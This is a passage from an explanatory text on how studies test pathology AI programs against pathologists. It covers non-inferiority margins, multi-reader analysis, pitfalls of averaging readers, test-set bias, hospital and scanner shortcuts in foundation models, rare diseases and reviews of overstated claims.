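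Researchers can account for the shared slides with a bootstrap. They draw slides at random from their set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size, and then recalculate the difference. They repeat both steps thousands of times and take the range that contains 95% of the results. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for a prostate cancer program, plans the same comparison of average agreements as the coeliac study, but with bootstrap intervals.

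### Fixing a margin in advance

To show that a program is no worse than a pathologist, researchers have to reverse the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the program is worse by at least a set amount, the non-inferiority margin, and the data have to rule this out. The test has four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose a measure, such as accuracy, and the largest shortfall they would still accept.
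2. The program and the pathologist read the same slides, and the researchers score both against the same reference standard.
3. The researchers count the discordant pairs, which are the slides that only one of the two got right.
4. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference. The program passes only if the whole interval lies above the accepted shortfall.

Let *n* be the number of slides, *b* the number that only the program got right and *c* the number that only the pathologist got right. Then:

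difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √[(*b* + *c*) / *n* − ((*b* − *c*) / *n*)²] / √*n*

The program passes if the difference minus 1.645 standard errors is above the negative of the margin. The factor 1.645 sets the one-sided error at 5%, so a program that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and there are 250 slides, 25 of them discordant. If the program is right on 11 of the 25 and the pathologist on 14, the program is 1.2 points behind. The lower limit is −4.5 points, so the program passes. If the split is 9 to 16, the program is 2.8 points behind, the lower limit is −6.1 and it fails. This second result is inconclusive, because the upper limit is +0.5 points and the program may be no worse than the pathologist.

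The same quantities determine how many slides a study needs. If the program and the pathologist are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing requires:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of discordant pairs / margin²

With 10% discordant pairs and a 5-point margin, this is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 247, or about 250 slides.

| Margin | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 31 | 62 | 124 |
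| 5 points | 124 | 248 | 495 |
| 2 points | 773 | 1,546 | 3,092 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of slides. A study of 30 slides with 10% discordant pairs has an 80% chance of success only if the margin is about 14 points, which few doctors would accept. If the program is really one point worse than the pathologist, the study with a 5-point margin needs about 390 slides instead of 250.

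A study needs far fewer slides if the program and the pathologist read the same ones. If each were right on 90% of slides but they read separate sets, the study would need about 445 slides for each, or 890 in total.

These numbers apply to accuracy. A test of sensitivity needs about 250 diseased slides, because sensitivity is calculated only from slides with disease. The Edinburgh set had 88 coeliac scans among 644, so a set with the same mix would need about 1,800 scans to include 250 coeliac ones.

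The margin has to be chosen on clinical rather than statistical grounds. A 5-point margin on sensitivity means accepting up to five more missed cases for every 100 patients with the disease, and whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the patients whose disease is missed. A program can also meet this margin while being demonstrably worse than the pathologist, for example if a very large study puts its sensitivity between 1 and 3 points below the pathologist's.

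Errors in the reference standard make the test easier to pass. If the reference is right on 90% of slides and its errors are independent of those of the program and the pathologist, the measured difference in accuracy between the two shrinks by a fifth. A program that is truly 6 points worse then appears only 4.8 points worse, within a 5-point margin.

### Digital slides against the microscope

Makers of slide scanners have run large non-inferiority tests to show that pathologists diagnose as well on a screen as with a microscope. *Whole Slide Imaging Versus Microscopy for Primary Diagnosis in Surgical Pathology* (Mukhopadhyay, Feldman and colleagues) reports the 1,992-case comparison described earlier, which tested the Philips scanner at four US institutions. Philips funded the study and employed three of its authors.

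Four pathologists at each institution read its cases once on screen and once under the microscope, waiting at least about four weeks between readings to reduce the chance of remembering a case. Pathologists from elsewhere, who did not know which method had produced each diagnosis, then compared it with the sign-out diagnosis. They recorded a major disagreement if the difference would have changed the patient's care.

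The rate of major disagreement was 4.9% on screen and 4.6% under the microscope. The difference before rounding was 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.0. Digital reading passed because the whole interval was well below the 4-point margin.

That margin was generous, since it would have allowed major disagreements almost to double, from 4.6% to 8.6%. The result is convincing because the interval rules out an increase of much more than one percentage point, so it would have met a much stricter margin.

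*Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* (Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested a Roche scanner against the same 4-point margin that earlier scanners cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to meet. Sixteen pathologists at four sites read 2,047 cases both on screen and under the microscope. Their diagnoses matched the sign-out diagnosis in 92.0% of readings on screen and 92.6% under the microscope. The difference was −0.61 points, with an interval from −1.59 to 0.35, so the scanner passed.

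Earlier scanner studies had also required the upper limit for major disagreements on screen to be no more than 7%. The Roche study did not adopt this second criterion and would have failed it, with a rate of 8.0% and an upper limit of 9.3%. Wharton and colleagues attribute the high rate mainly to long sign-out reports, which were hard to compare with the readers' short diagnoses. The microscope readings had a similar rate, 7.4%, which supports the view that the scanner was not the main cause. This similarity also shows why a study needs a human comparison under the same conditions.

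A program is harder to test than a scanner. In a scanner study, each pathologist reads the same cases on screen and under the microscope and tends to repeat the same mistakes, so discordant pairs, in which only one of the two readings is wrong, are rare. In the Philips study, only the screen diagnosis was in major disagreement with the reference diagnosis in 157 pairs, and only the microscope diagnosis in 127, together fewer than 4% of all pairs. The review *Digital Pathology* cites a meta-analysis in which screen and glass diagnoses matched for 98.3% of 10,410 samples. A program and a pathologist are likely to err on different slides more often, so the same margin requires more slides.

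### Readers are a sample too

In the Roche study, the same pathologist's scores by microscope and on screen usually differed less than the scores of two pathologists at the same site. The result of comparing a system with a handful of pathologists therefore depends a good deal on which pathologists are chosen.

Researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about pathologists in general, not just about the four or five who took part. Their readers are then a sample from a larger group, just as their slides are. Multi-reader multi-case analysis allows for both kinds of chance. In simplified form, the uncertainty in a comparison between a program and the average of *R* pathologists on *N* slides is:

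variance = (variation between readers) / *R* + (variation between slides) / *N* + (remaining variation) / (*R* × *N*)

Adding slides shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose pathologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. With four pathologists, the 95% interval for the average accuracy of all pathologists is about ±8 points, even if each of the four reads an unlimited number of slides. With ten pathologists, it is about ±3.6 points.

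Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish three kinds of analysis, which support different conclusions.

| What the analysis treats as a sample | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|
| Readers and cases | Similar readers with similar cases |
| Cases only | These particular readers with similar cases |
| Readers only | Similar readers with these particular cases |

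In a worked example, Hillis and Schartz calculated how large a new study would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. They used data from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two types of MRI scan from 114 patients, with average AUCs of 0.941 and 0.897. If both readers and cases are treated as samples, a study with six readers would need 170 cases and one with five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Treating the readers as fixed reduces the number of cases needed considerably, but the result then applies only to those readers.

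Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for drawing conclusions about readers in general. If a study has fewer, they advise researchers to treat the readers as fixed and say so. They complain that papers too often omit which populations the conclusions apply to.

Two studies from 2026 show both approaches. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians assessed voice-box disease in 192 people with and without a program's help. The researchers bootstrapped the clinicians and the patients separately, so the intervals allow for variation in both. *FOCUS* (2026) compares a program for diagnosing brain and spinal cord tissue during surgery with the average of six readers. The researchers shuffled the results by case only, which can show whether the program would beat those six readers on new cases, but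 not whether it would beat six other readers.

A test of similarity can require many cases even with few readers. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) includes a sample-size calculation for showing that a program performs a visual task on MRI images about as well as people do. The required sample was four readers and at least 640 cases, with each reader seeing a different quarter of the cases.

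The coeliac comparison used four pathologists, the minimum that Hillis and Schartz recommend, but its t-test treated the pairs, rather than the pathologists or the slides, as a sample.

### Averaging sensitivity and specificity

Researchers who have several readers often average their sensitivities and specificities and plot the two averages as one "average pathologist". This makes the readers look worse than they are.

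Readers with equal skill can have different thresholds. One pathologist may diagnose coeliac disease at the first sign of damage, which gives high sensitivity and low specificity. Another may wait for unmistakable changes, which has the opposite effect. Both can lie on the same ROC curve, just as one program does at two thresholds. But the curve bends towards perfect performance, so the midpoint between two points on it falls below the curve.

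Suppose one reader has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and an equally skilled reader has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Their average sensitivity and average specificity are both 82.5%. ROC analysis commonly assumes that the scores for diseased and disease-free slides follow two normal distributions with equal spread. Under that assumption, a reader with the same skill and a balanced threshold would reach about 86% on both measures.

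| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reader | 95% | 70% |
| Strict reader | 70% | 95% |
| Average of the two | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Equally skilled reader with a balanced threshold | 86% | 86% |
| Program | 84% | 84% |

The program in the last row is less skilled than either reader, even though it appears to beat their average on both sensitivity and specificity. If its developers lowered its threshold until its specificity matched the cautious reader's 70%, its sensitivity would be about 93%, below that reader's 95%.

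*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) recommends fitting one summary ROC curve through all the readers' points, a method used in meta-analysis to combine several studies of a test. This method also accounts for the number of readers, whereas confidence intervals around separate averages of sensitivity and specificity almost always reflect only the number of cases.

They applied it to several well-known papers. In the melanoma part of the 2017 dermatology study, the program's AUC was 0.94, while the summary curve for 22 dermatologists had an AUC of 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98). On this analysis, the dermatologists as a group were better than the program, although most of their individual points fell below its curve in the original graph.

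The second example is CheXNet, a program for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers called it "radiologist-level" and reported that it scored significantly better than the average of four radiologists. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer calculated an area under the curve of 0.73 for the radiologists, compared with 0.77 for the program. The radiologists' interval was wide, from 0.66 to 0.83, because there were only four of them and about 60 cases of pneumonia, so the evidence for a real difference was weak.

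These reanalyses also have limits. For most of the papers, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the readers' scores by eye from published graphs. Each reader also contributes only one point, so much of the summary curve may lie in regions with no data, and the area under it depends on the shape assumed for it. The dermatologists' 0.97 is good evidence that the simple average understated their performance, but weaker evidence that they outperformed the program by exactly 0.03.

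To avoid averaging across readers, the mammography analysis in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses a single radiologist, which leaves out variation between readers. Another option is to ask readers for a confidence score instead of a yes or no, which gives each of them a full ROC curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that doctors do not report diagnoses this way, so the scores may not reflect how they work.

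### Comparing readers without a consensus diagnosis

All the tests of accuracy above need a reference standard, and readers who helped to set it have an advantage. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, a study of prolonged seizures on brain-wave recordings, one reviewer's sensitivity was 87.5% against the majority opinion of all reviewers but 75% when the researchers left that reviewer out of the majority. The same change raised the program's sensitivity from 87.5% to 100%. There were at most eight seizure cases, so each one had a large effect on these percentages.

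Several methods avoid this problem by comparing readers only with other readers.

**Nested pairwise frames.** Researchers at PathAI, a company that makes pathology software, developed this method for programs that label individual cells and areas of tissue. A pathologist would need months to label a whole slide this way, so the researchers select small squares, called frames, and have several pathologists label everything in them. Gerardin, Shamshoian and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Statistical Benchmarking of Digital Pathology Models Using Pairwise Frames Evaluation*, describe the calculation. With three pathologists, A, B and C, it works as follows:

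1. Set A aside and treat B's labels as correct, then C's. Average the program's scores against the two.
2. Score A against B and C in the same way, and subtract A's average from the program's.
3. Repeat the process with B set aside, then with C, and average the three differences.

The researchers then bootstrap the slides and the frames within them to get an interval, which they can compare with a margin.

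Gerardin and colleagues tested a program for melanoma tissue on 200 frames that four pathologists had labelled. Most differences between the program and the pathologists were within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the program found more of the marked dead tissue than the pathologists did and was wrong more often when it labelled tissue as dead, which suggests it applied the label too freely. It did the same with plasma cells, a type of immune cell, in a second test on 315 smaller frames, and a single overall score could have hidden both problems.

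If every pathologist labels every frame and the score is simple agreement, this method and the coeliac study's calculation both give the program's average agreement with pathologists minus the pathologists' average agreement with each other. This method's interval is better because it allows for the shared slides. However, the default bootstrap does not resample the pathologists, so the result applies only to those who took part.

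An **interchangeability test** examines whether readers would disagree more often if one of them switched to a new method. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* applies this test to a shortened MRI scan. The researchers measured how often two readers agreed when both used the standard scan, and how often they agreed when one used the shortened version. The first rate minus the second is the individual equivalence index. If the upper end of its confidence interval is below a margin fixed in advance, the researchers call the two methods interchangeable.

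For measurements such as lengths or volumes, the index uses squared differences. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow* used this version to compare a program with three experts measuring heart ultrasound scans:

index = (*Q*ₜ − *Q*ᵣ) / (*Q*ᵣ / 2)

Here *Q*ₜ is the average squared difference between the program and an expert, and *Q*ᵣ is the average squared difference between two experts. If *Q*ₜ is 20 and *Q*ᵣ is 16, the index is 4 / 8 = 0.5. An index of 0 means the program differs from experts as much as experts differ from each other, and a negative index means it differs less.

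The margin can also have a direct clinical meaning. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of hip X-rays in children, required the upper limit of the index's square root to be below 3 degrees.

The coeliac study's comparison amounts to an interchangeability test without a margin. Its index is 0.903 − 0.905 = −0.002, but the reconstructed interval extends about 8 percentage points in the unfavourable direction. The program would therefore have failed a test with a 5-point margin.

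Despite their name, these tests measure agreement, which is not enough to show that a hospital could safely replace a reader. The program in the earlier 100-slide example was right on only 70 slides, yet its index would be zero. With enough slides, such a program could pass an interchangeability test or a pairwise frames evaluation.

**The alternative annotator test.** *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for large language models, which are programs trained mainly on text. Researchers increasingly use them to label data in place of people. The test needs at least three human readers, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. Researchers set one person aside and check, for each item, whether the program or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both. The program wins against that person if the share of items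 counted for it is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. Researchers repeat this for each person, correct for the number of tests, and accept the program if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a program, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the human readers are experts. That is very lenient for a diagnosis. Suppose that, on 100 slides, a pathologist agrees with colleagues better than the program does on 15, the program agrees with them better on 5, and the two tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the program's share is 0.85 and the pathologist's is 0.95. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than 0.2, so the program wins. If the result is the same against all three pathologists, the program passes the test, even though it did worse than the pathologist three times as often as it did better.

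One of the ten datasets contained images of skin lesions that six trained people had scored for signs of melanoma. With an allowance of 0.15, one of the four models won against all six people and another won against none. The models performed well on colour but poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a program that always gives the human majority's answer gets a perfect score, even where the majority is wrong. This test therefore has the same weakness as the other methods.

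*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that works even if different people label different items. It compares the agreement within a group of three people with the agreement after the program replaces one of them. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, so it is larger for tasks on which people disagree more. If human agreement is 0.81 on a kappa-like scale, the program may lower it by at most 0.019, and if human agreement is 0.50, by at most 0.05.

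Omar and colleagues could check the test against known answers for one collection of everyday photographs. They tried 45 combinations of model and instructions. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the people were right 94% of the time, so agreement with them was good evidence of accuracy. Agreement with pathologists on borderline biopsies may be much weaker evidence. In simulations, a program that answered at random began to pass when agreement among the humans fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

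## How the choice of test slides affects the result

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the selection of slides, but only among the kinds of slides that researchers tested. If they tested no blurred scans, rare diseases or slides from a certain scanner, they could add thousands more slides of the same kinds without learning how well the program performs on the missing ones.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

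The Cambridge group's 2022 coeliac program had an easier test than its successor because Denholm and colleagues used only clear cases, leaving out mild and ambiguous biopsies. The slides from Heartlands Hospital came either from patients with obvious damage (Marsh stage 2 or above), most of whom also had coeliac antibodies, or from people with no extra lymphocytes and no antibodies. On new slides from the training hospitals, the program was right 96.5% of the time.

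Removing doubtful cases raises scores because a program makes most of its errors on slides that resemble both groups. Suppose a program reads these 200 slides:

| Type of slide | Slides | Program right |
|---|---|---|
| Coeliac, severe damage | 70 | 69 |
| Coeliac, mild damage | 30 | 21 |
| Normal | 80 | 79 |
| Another disease | 20 | 14 |

On the full set of test slides, the program's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 93%. If the researchers drop the mild cases and the other diseases, both figures rise to about 99%, although the program has not changed.

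*Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) calls this distortion spectrum bias. It advises researchers to select patients consecutively or at random instead of separately collecting people who clearly have the disease and people who are clearly healthy. If the disease is rare, researchers can include every patient who has it and a random sample of those who don't, though this gives a narrower range of disease-free cases.

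An easy test set can also hide a difference between a program and pathologists. If both are right on 99% of clear slides, they look equal, even if the pathologists would do much better on doubtful ones.

The 2025 test set was more realistic, but only 31 of its 644 scans showed a condition other than coeliac disease. The program raised 12 false alarms among the 556 scans without coeliac disease, a specificity of 97.8%. That figure would be the same however many of the 12 fell on the 31 scans with other conditions. If all 12 did, the program was right on only 19 of the 31 (61%), and its specificity would drop to about 92% at a hospital where other diseases were as common as in the training data.

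The results on the training hospitals' slides make that worst case unlikely. About a fifth of the non-coeliac scans from those hospitals showed another disease, and average specificity on the held-back portions was 97.2%. Even if every false alarm had been a scan showing another disease, the models would have classified about 86% of such scans correctly. However, each model had been trained on other scans from the same hospitals.

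### How common the disease is

A test set can also contain the right kinds of slide in the wrong proportions, which distorts the predictive values. If *p* is the share of slides with the disease, and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, then:

positive predictive value = *p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

The table keeps the coeliac program's sensitivity at 95.5% and its specificity at 97.8%, and changes only the share of coeliac slides.

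| Share of coeliac slides | Example | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.8% | Heartlands training scans | 97% | 96.4% |
| 13.7% | Edinburgh test scans | 87.5% | 99.3% |
| 6.6% | Addenbrooke's training scans | 75% | 99.7% |
| 5% | – | 70% | 99.8% |
| 3% | – | 57% | 99.9% |

At a frequency of 3%, more than four in ten positive calls would be wrong. Accuracy would still rise slightly, from 97.5% to 97.7%, so it would not show the problem. Chalkidou and colleagues therefore want researchers to report predictive values at the frequency found in the population the program will serve.

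Keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed is a simplification. A hospital where coeliac disease is rarer may also see milder cases and a different range of other diseases, which would change both.

### New hospitals and new scanners

Two laboratories can produce visibly different slides from similar tissue. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, explain that section thickness and staining solutions affect how a section looks. Scanners also differ in illumination, resolution and image compression.

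When these differences coincide with the diagnosis, a network can use them as a shortcut, as it could have with the Heartlands slides in the coeliac training data. Testing the network on randomly selected slides from the same hospitals will not reveal the shortcut, because those slides contain the same link between hospital and diagnosis.

Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues, in *Designing deep learning studies in cancer diagnostics*, describe a radiology program that detected pneumonia partly by using the metal markers that technicians place on patients to distinguish left from right. Both the markers and the frequency of pneumonia often differed between hospitals. The program did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

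Performance can also fall sharply in pathology when the test slides come from new hospitals. In *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, the type of network used in the 2025 coeliac program, to find cancer in small squares of lymph node tissue from three hospitals. On other patients from those hospitals, its AUC was 0.978 and its sensitivity was 66%. At two new hospitals, its AUC fell to 0.735 and 0.766, and its sensitivity to 25% and 45%.

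This result probably exaggerates the risk for the coeliac program. Siddique and colleagues trained the network from scratch on only 20 patients, as a baseline for their own method. The two new hospitals contributed eight and nine patients, so the intervals are very wide (0.39–0.87 for the lower AUC).

Scores can also fall at new hospitals because the slides are harder to classify. Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues trained a program on 326 slides from Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire to sort bowel polyps into four common types (*Deep Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Colorectal Polyps on Histopathology Slides*, 2019). They tested it on 157 further slides from Dartmouth and 238 from 24 other institutions. The reference standard was the majority vote of five Dartmouth specialists.

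| | Dartmouth slides | Slides from 24 other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Program's accuracy | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Local pathologists' accuracy | 91.4% | 86.6% |
| Kappa among the five specialists | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The program scored 6.5 percentage points lower on the outside slides. The local pathologists who had made the original diagnoses also scored 4.8 points lower, and the specialists agreed with each other less, so harder slides probably explain part of the program's drop. Differences in convention may explain some of the pathologists' drop, because everyone was scored against the diagnoses of Dartmouth specialists. A pathologist elsewhere who distinguished two polyp types differently would be marked wrong on some slides.

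The program and the outside pathologists had almost the same average accuracy but made different errors. The pathologists labelled 46% of tubular adenomas as tubulovillous or villous, compared with 23% for the program. The program labelled 28% of hyperplastic polyps as sessile serrated adenomas, compared with 14% for the pathologists.

Wei and colleagues borrowed the outside slides and scanned them all at Dartmouth, on the same scanner model as the training slides. The test therefore covers differences in cutting and staining but not in scanning. They also removed 15 poor-quality slides and left out rarer polyp types and entirely normal tissue.

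The 2025 coeliac test has a similar gap, since Edinburgh used the same scanner model as Glasgow. The 2022 program was tested on slides from a new hospital, Sheba Medical Centre in Israel, and a new scanner model. It classified 32 of 34 slides correctly, but these were all clear cases, and the 95% interval is about 81% to 98%. Neither study tested a program on an unfamiliar scanner and a realistic mix of diseases at the same time.

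### How foundation models encode the hospital

Many developers now start with a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides, usually without diagnostic labels. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, and the developers train a much smaller program to make a diagnosis from these features. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that these models generalise much better than earlier single-purpose networks. But pretraining tends to make a model capture any regular difference between images, including differences in staining and scanning.

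Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found this weakness in all of them. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that a patch's source hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a program had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

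Information about the hospital does no harm if the final program ignores it, so it matters whether the hospital or the disease has more influence on the features. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measure this for each patch. For a tumour patch from hospital A, they find the five most similar tumour patches from other hospitals and the five most similar normal patches from A. If *d*₁ is the average distance to the tumour patches and *d*₂ the average distance to the normal ones, then:

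margin = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

If *d*₁ is 0.2 and *d*₂ is 0.3, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive when the patch lies closer to tissue with the same diagnosis and negative when it lies closer to tissue from the same hospital.

On lymph node tissue, 13 of 20 models had a positive median margin, and the highest median was 0.20. The share of patches on which the hospital mattered at least as much as the diagnosis ranged from 9% for the best model to 99% for the worst. When Grisi and colleagues trained programs on data in which hospital and diagnosis coincided, models with higher margins lost less accuracy.

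Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a similar experiment on whole slides. They selected training slides from two hospitals so that the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger in steps, then tested the programs on slides with no such link. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if both hospitals have the same mix of diagnoses and 1 if each supplies only one diagnosis. Accuracy fell as V rose, and the drop was substantial in most settings.

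The same formula gives a V of about 0.43 for the 2025 coeliac training set. The coeliac group used stain normalisation, which Carretero and colleagues deliberately omitted. Stain normalisation may have helped, but Homeyer and colleagues cite a study of slides from many hospitals in which common colour corrections did not stop networks from learning hospital-specific features. Carretero and colleagues also tried a standard statistical correction on the features, which improved results in 14 of 48 settings and worsened them in the other 34.

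In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) examined how these differences affect predictions for individual patients. They used two slides from each of 2,875 people with bowel cancer, one prepared and scanned in the UK and the other stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. They then used eight foundation models to build programs that predicted the patient's outcome. Two scans from the same patient led to the same prediction about 80% of the time with the least consistent model and 90–93% with the six most consistent.

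They then changed the training to penalize a program for giving different answers about the same tissue on different scanners. Agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight models, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This remedy is practical because it leaves the foundation model unchanged, but developers need training slides scanned on at least two machines.

### Diseases missing from the training data

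A program with a fixed list of answers has to choose one of them even when the disease was not in its training data. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) show how often this could happen. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, ten findings accounted for about 90% of stomach and colon biopsies, and the other 10% included 56 different diseases, many of them cancers.

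On average, each of the 56 diseases appears in fewer than two biopsies per thousand. A test set of 644 such biopsies would contain about one example of each, and a third or more of the diseases would probably be missing by chance. A program that recognised all the common findings and none of the rare diseases would still be right about 90% of the time.

Dippel and colleagues trained a network to recognise common findings and flag everything else. For the stomach program, they trained it on common stomach findings and used tissue from other organs, such as the kidney and liver, as examples of what to flag. The training data included none of the rare diseases. They scored each slide by averaging the scores of the 10% of patches that looked most unusual.

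The AUC for telling rare diseases from common findings was 0.950 in the stomach and 0.910 in the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital with a different type of scanner, it fell to 0.945 and 0.859. The program did best on cancers. It failed to recognise pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration of the colon, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria on the colon's surface. It also did poorly on collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two subtle forms of inflammation. Pathologists themselves need special stains to diagnose spirochaetosis and these forms of colitis.

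The program's difficulty in detecting a few conditions greatly reduced the amount of work it could save. With the threshold low enough to flag every rare disease in the Berlin set, it could clear 36% of stomach cases but only 4% of colon cases. When Dippel and colleagues left out pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis, the colon figure rose to 22%. *AI in medicine*, a press release from LMU, the Munich university involved, estimates that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically, which is far above the 4% for colon cases with all diseases included.

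Even the 36% depends on a threshold that the researchers set using the same slides. The Berlin set contained 200 slides with rare diseases. If a program with a threshold fixed beforehand missed none of 200 such slides, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Rare diseases are a major obstacle to claiming that a program can do a pathologist's whole job. Anomaly detection could flag a lymphoma that the coeliac program would label "not coeliac", but a pathologist would still have to name the disease. Nobody knows in advance which slides contain something rare, so unless the flagging is very reliable, a pathologist has to look at every slide.

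### Advice on compiling a test set

Homeyer and colleagues, a committee of developers, pathologists and researchers, recommend defining which images a program is meant to handle before collecting any. They then recommend taking every matching case from routine work over a set period, such as a year, at laboratories in several countries. They also advise keeping unusual tissue and artefacts, such as folds, air bubbles and pen marks, if these will occur in use.

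Excluding blurred scans can raise a program's reported accuracy. The 2022 coeliac program made two errors on the Israeli slides, both on scans with large out-of-focus areas. Denholm and colleagues treated this as a quality control problem and planned to reject blurred areas automatically. Excluding the two scans would raise accuracy from 94% to 100%, but the program would give no diagnosis for 6% of the slides. Chalkidou and colleagues advise researchers to report the share of patients whose images a program could not analyse.

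A test set should come from different hospitals than the training data. Homeyer and colleagues say researchers should use it only once, on the finished program. If developers test 20 versions on the same 250 slides, and every version is truly 90% accurate and makes independent errors, the best will score about 93.5% by luck. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. Chalkidou and colleagues allow testing a limited number of versions if the researchers decide beforehand how to choose them.

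Homeyer and colleagues also advise keeping the test slides secret and, ideally, having an independent body run the test. Kleppe and colleagues want researchers to write down their main analysis in advance, preferably in an online repository, so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards.

Researchers can calculate how many slides they need from the precision they want. The coeliac program's 95.5% sensitivity was measured on 88 scans, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98%. Estimating a sensitivity of about 95% to within 2 percentage points would take about 456 coeliac slides. A test set with Edinburgh's mix would need more than 3,300 slides in total to include that many, and one with only 3% coeliac slides would need about 15,000.

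Each important subgroup also needs enough slides, because a good average can hide poor results in a small group. Homeyer and colleagues cite gaps of more than 20% between subgroups. Researchers should check whether the subgroups differ in other ways too. The coeliac program was less accurate for Edinburgh patients aged 10 to 19, which Jaeckle and colleagues suggest may be due to the small number of scans. But only 7 of those 29 scans (24%) were normal, compared with 82% of the whole set, and 10 showed a disease other than coeliac disease. The lower accuracy may therefore be due to harder slides rather than the patients' age.

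Regulators have left much of the choice of test slides to developers. Homeyer and colleagues found that US requirements were more specific than European ones in 2022 and included challenging cases and separate results for subgroups. They found that neither set of rules specified how diverse a test set had to be, and they knew of no clear way to measure whether a collection of slides was representative.

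## What reviews of published claims have found

A program can match pathologists in one study because the reference standard was lenient, only a few pathologists read the slides, or the slides were easy. A systematic review reduces the influence of any one study by searching for all the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results. The first large reviews of claims that programs match doctors covered all kinds of medical images, and later ones focused on tissue slides.

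### Two early reviews

Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, looked for studies comparing health professionals with deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. Their search found 31,587 records, of which 82 studies qualified. In only 25 had researchers tested the program on outside data, and in only 14 of those had the professionals and the program read the same images. The pooled results from these 14 studies were close:

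| | Deep learning (95% interval) | Health professionals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0–90.2) | 86.4% (79.9–91.0) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1–96.4) | 90.5% (80.6–95.7) |

Liu and colleagues called the two groups' performance equivalent, a stronger claim than these intervals support. If the two sensitivity estimates were independent, the interval for their difference would run from about −6 to +7 percentage points. The analysis used only the most accurate result from each study, which probably raised both groups' scores.

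The review warned that few studies had made a proper comparison and that poor reporting limited its conclusions. The trade site HealthExec repeated some of these caveats, but under the headline *AI proves as good as physicians at interpreting medical images*.

In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), Nagendran, Chen and colleagues examined how researchers worded such claims in 81 non-randomised studies that compared a program with at least one expert. They excluded studies in which the human readers had helped set the reference standard.

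| Comparison in the abstract | Studies |
|---|---|
| Program better than clinicians | 23 |
| Program comparable or better | 13 |
| Program comparable | 25 |
| Program helps clinicians do better | 14 |
| Program not better | 2 |
| No specific comparison | 4 |

Of the 81 abstracts, 61 described the program as at least comparable. Only nine mentioned a need for further prospective trials, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases. None of the 23 abstracts that called the program better mentioned this need.

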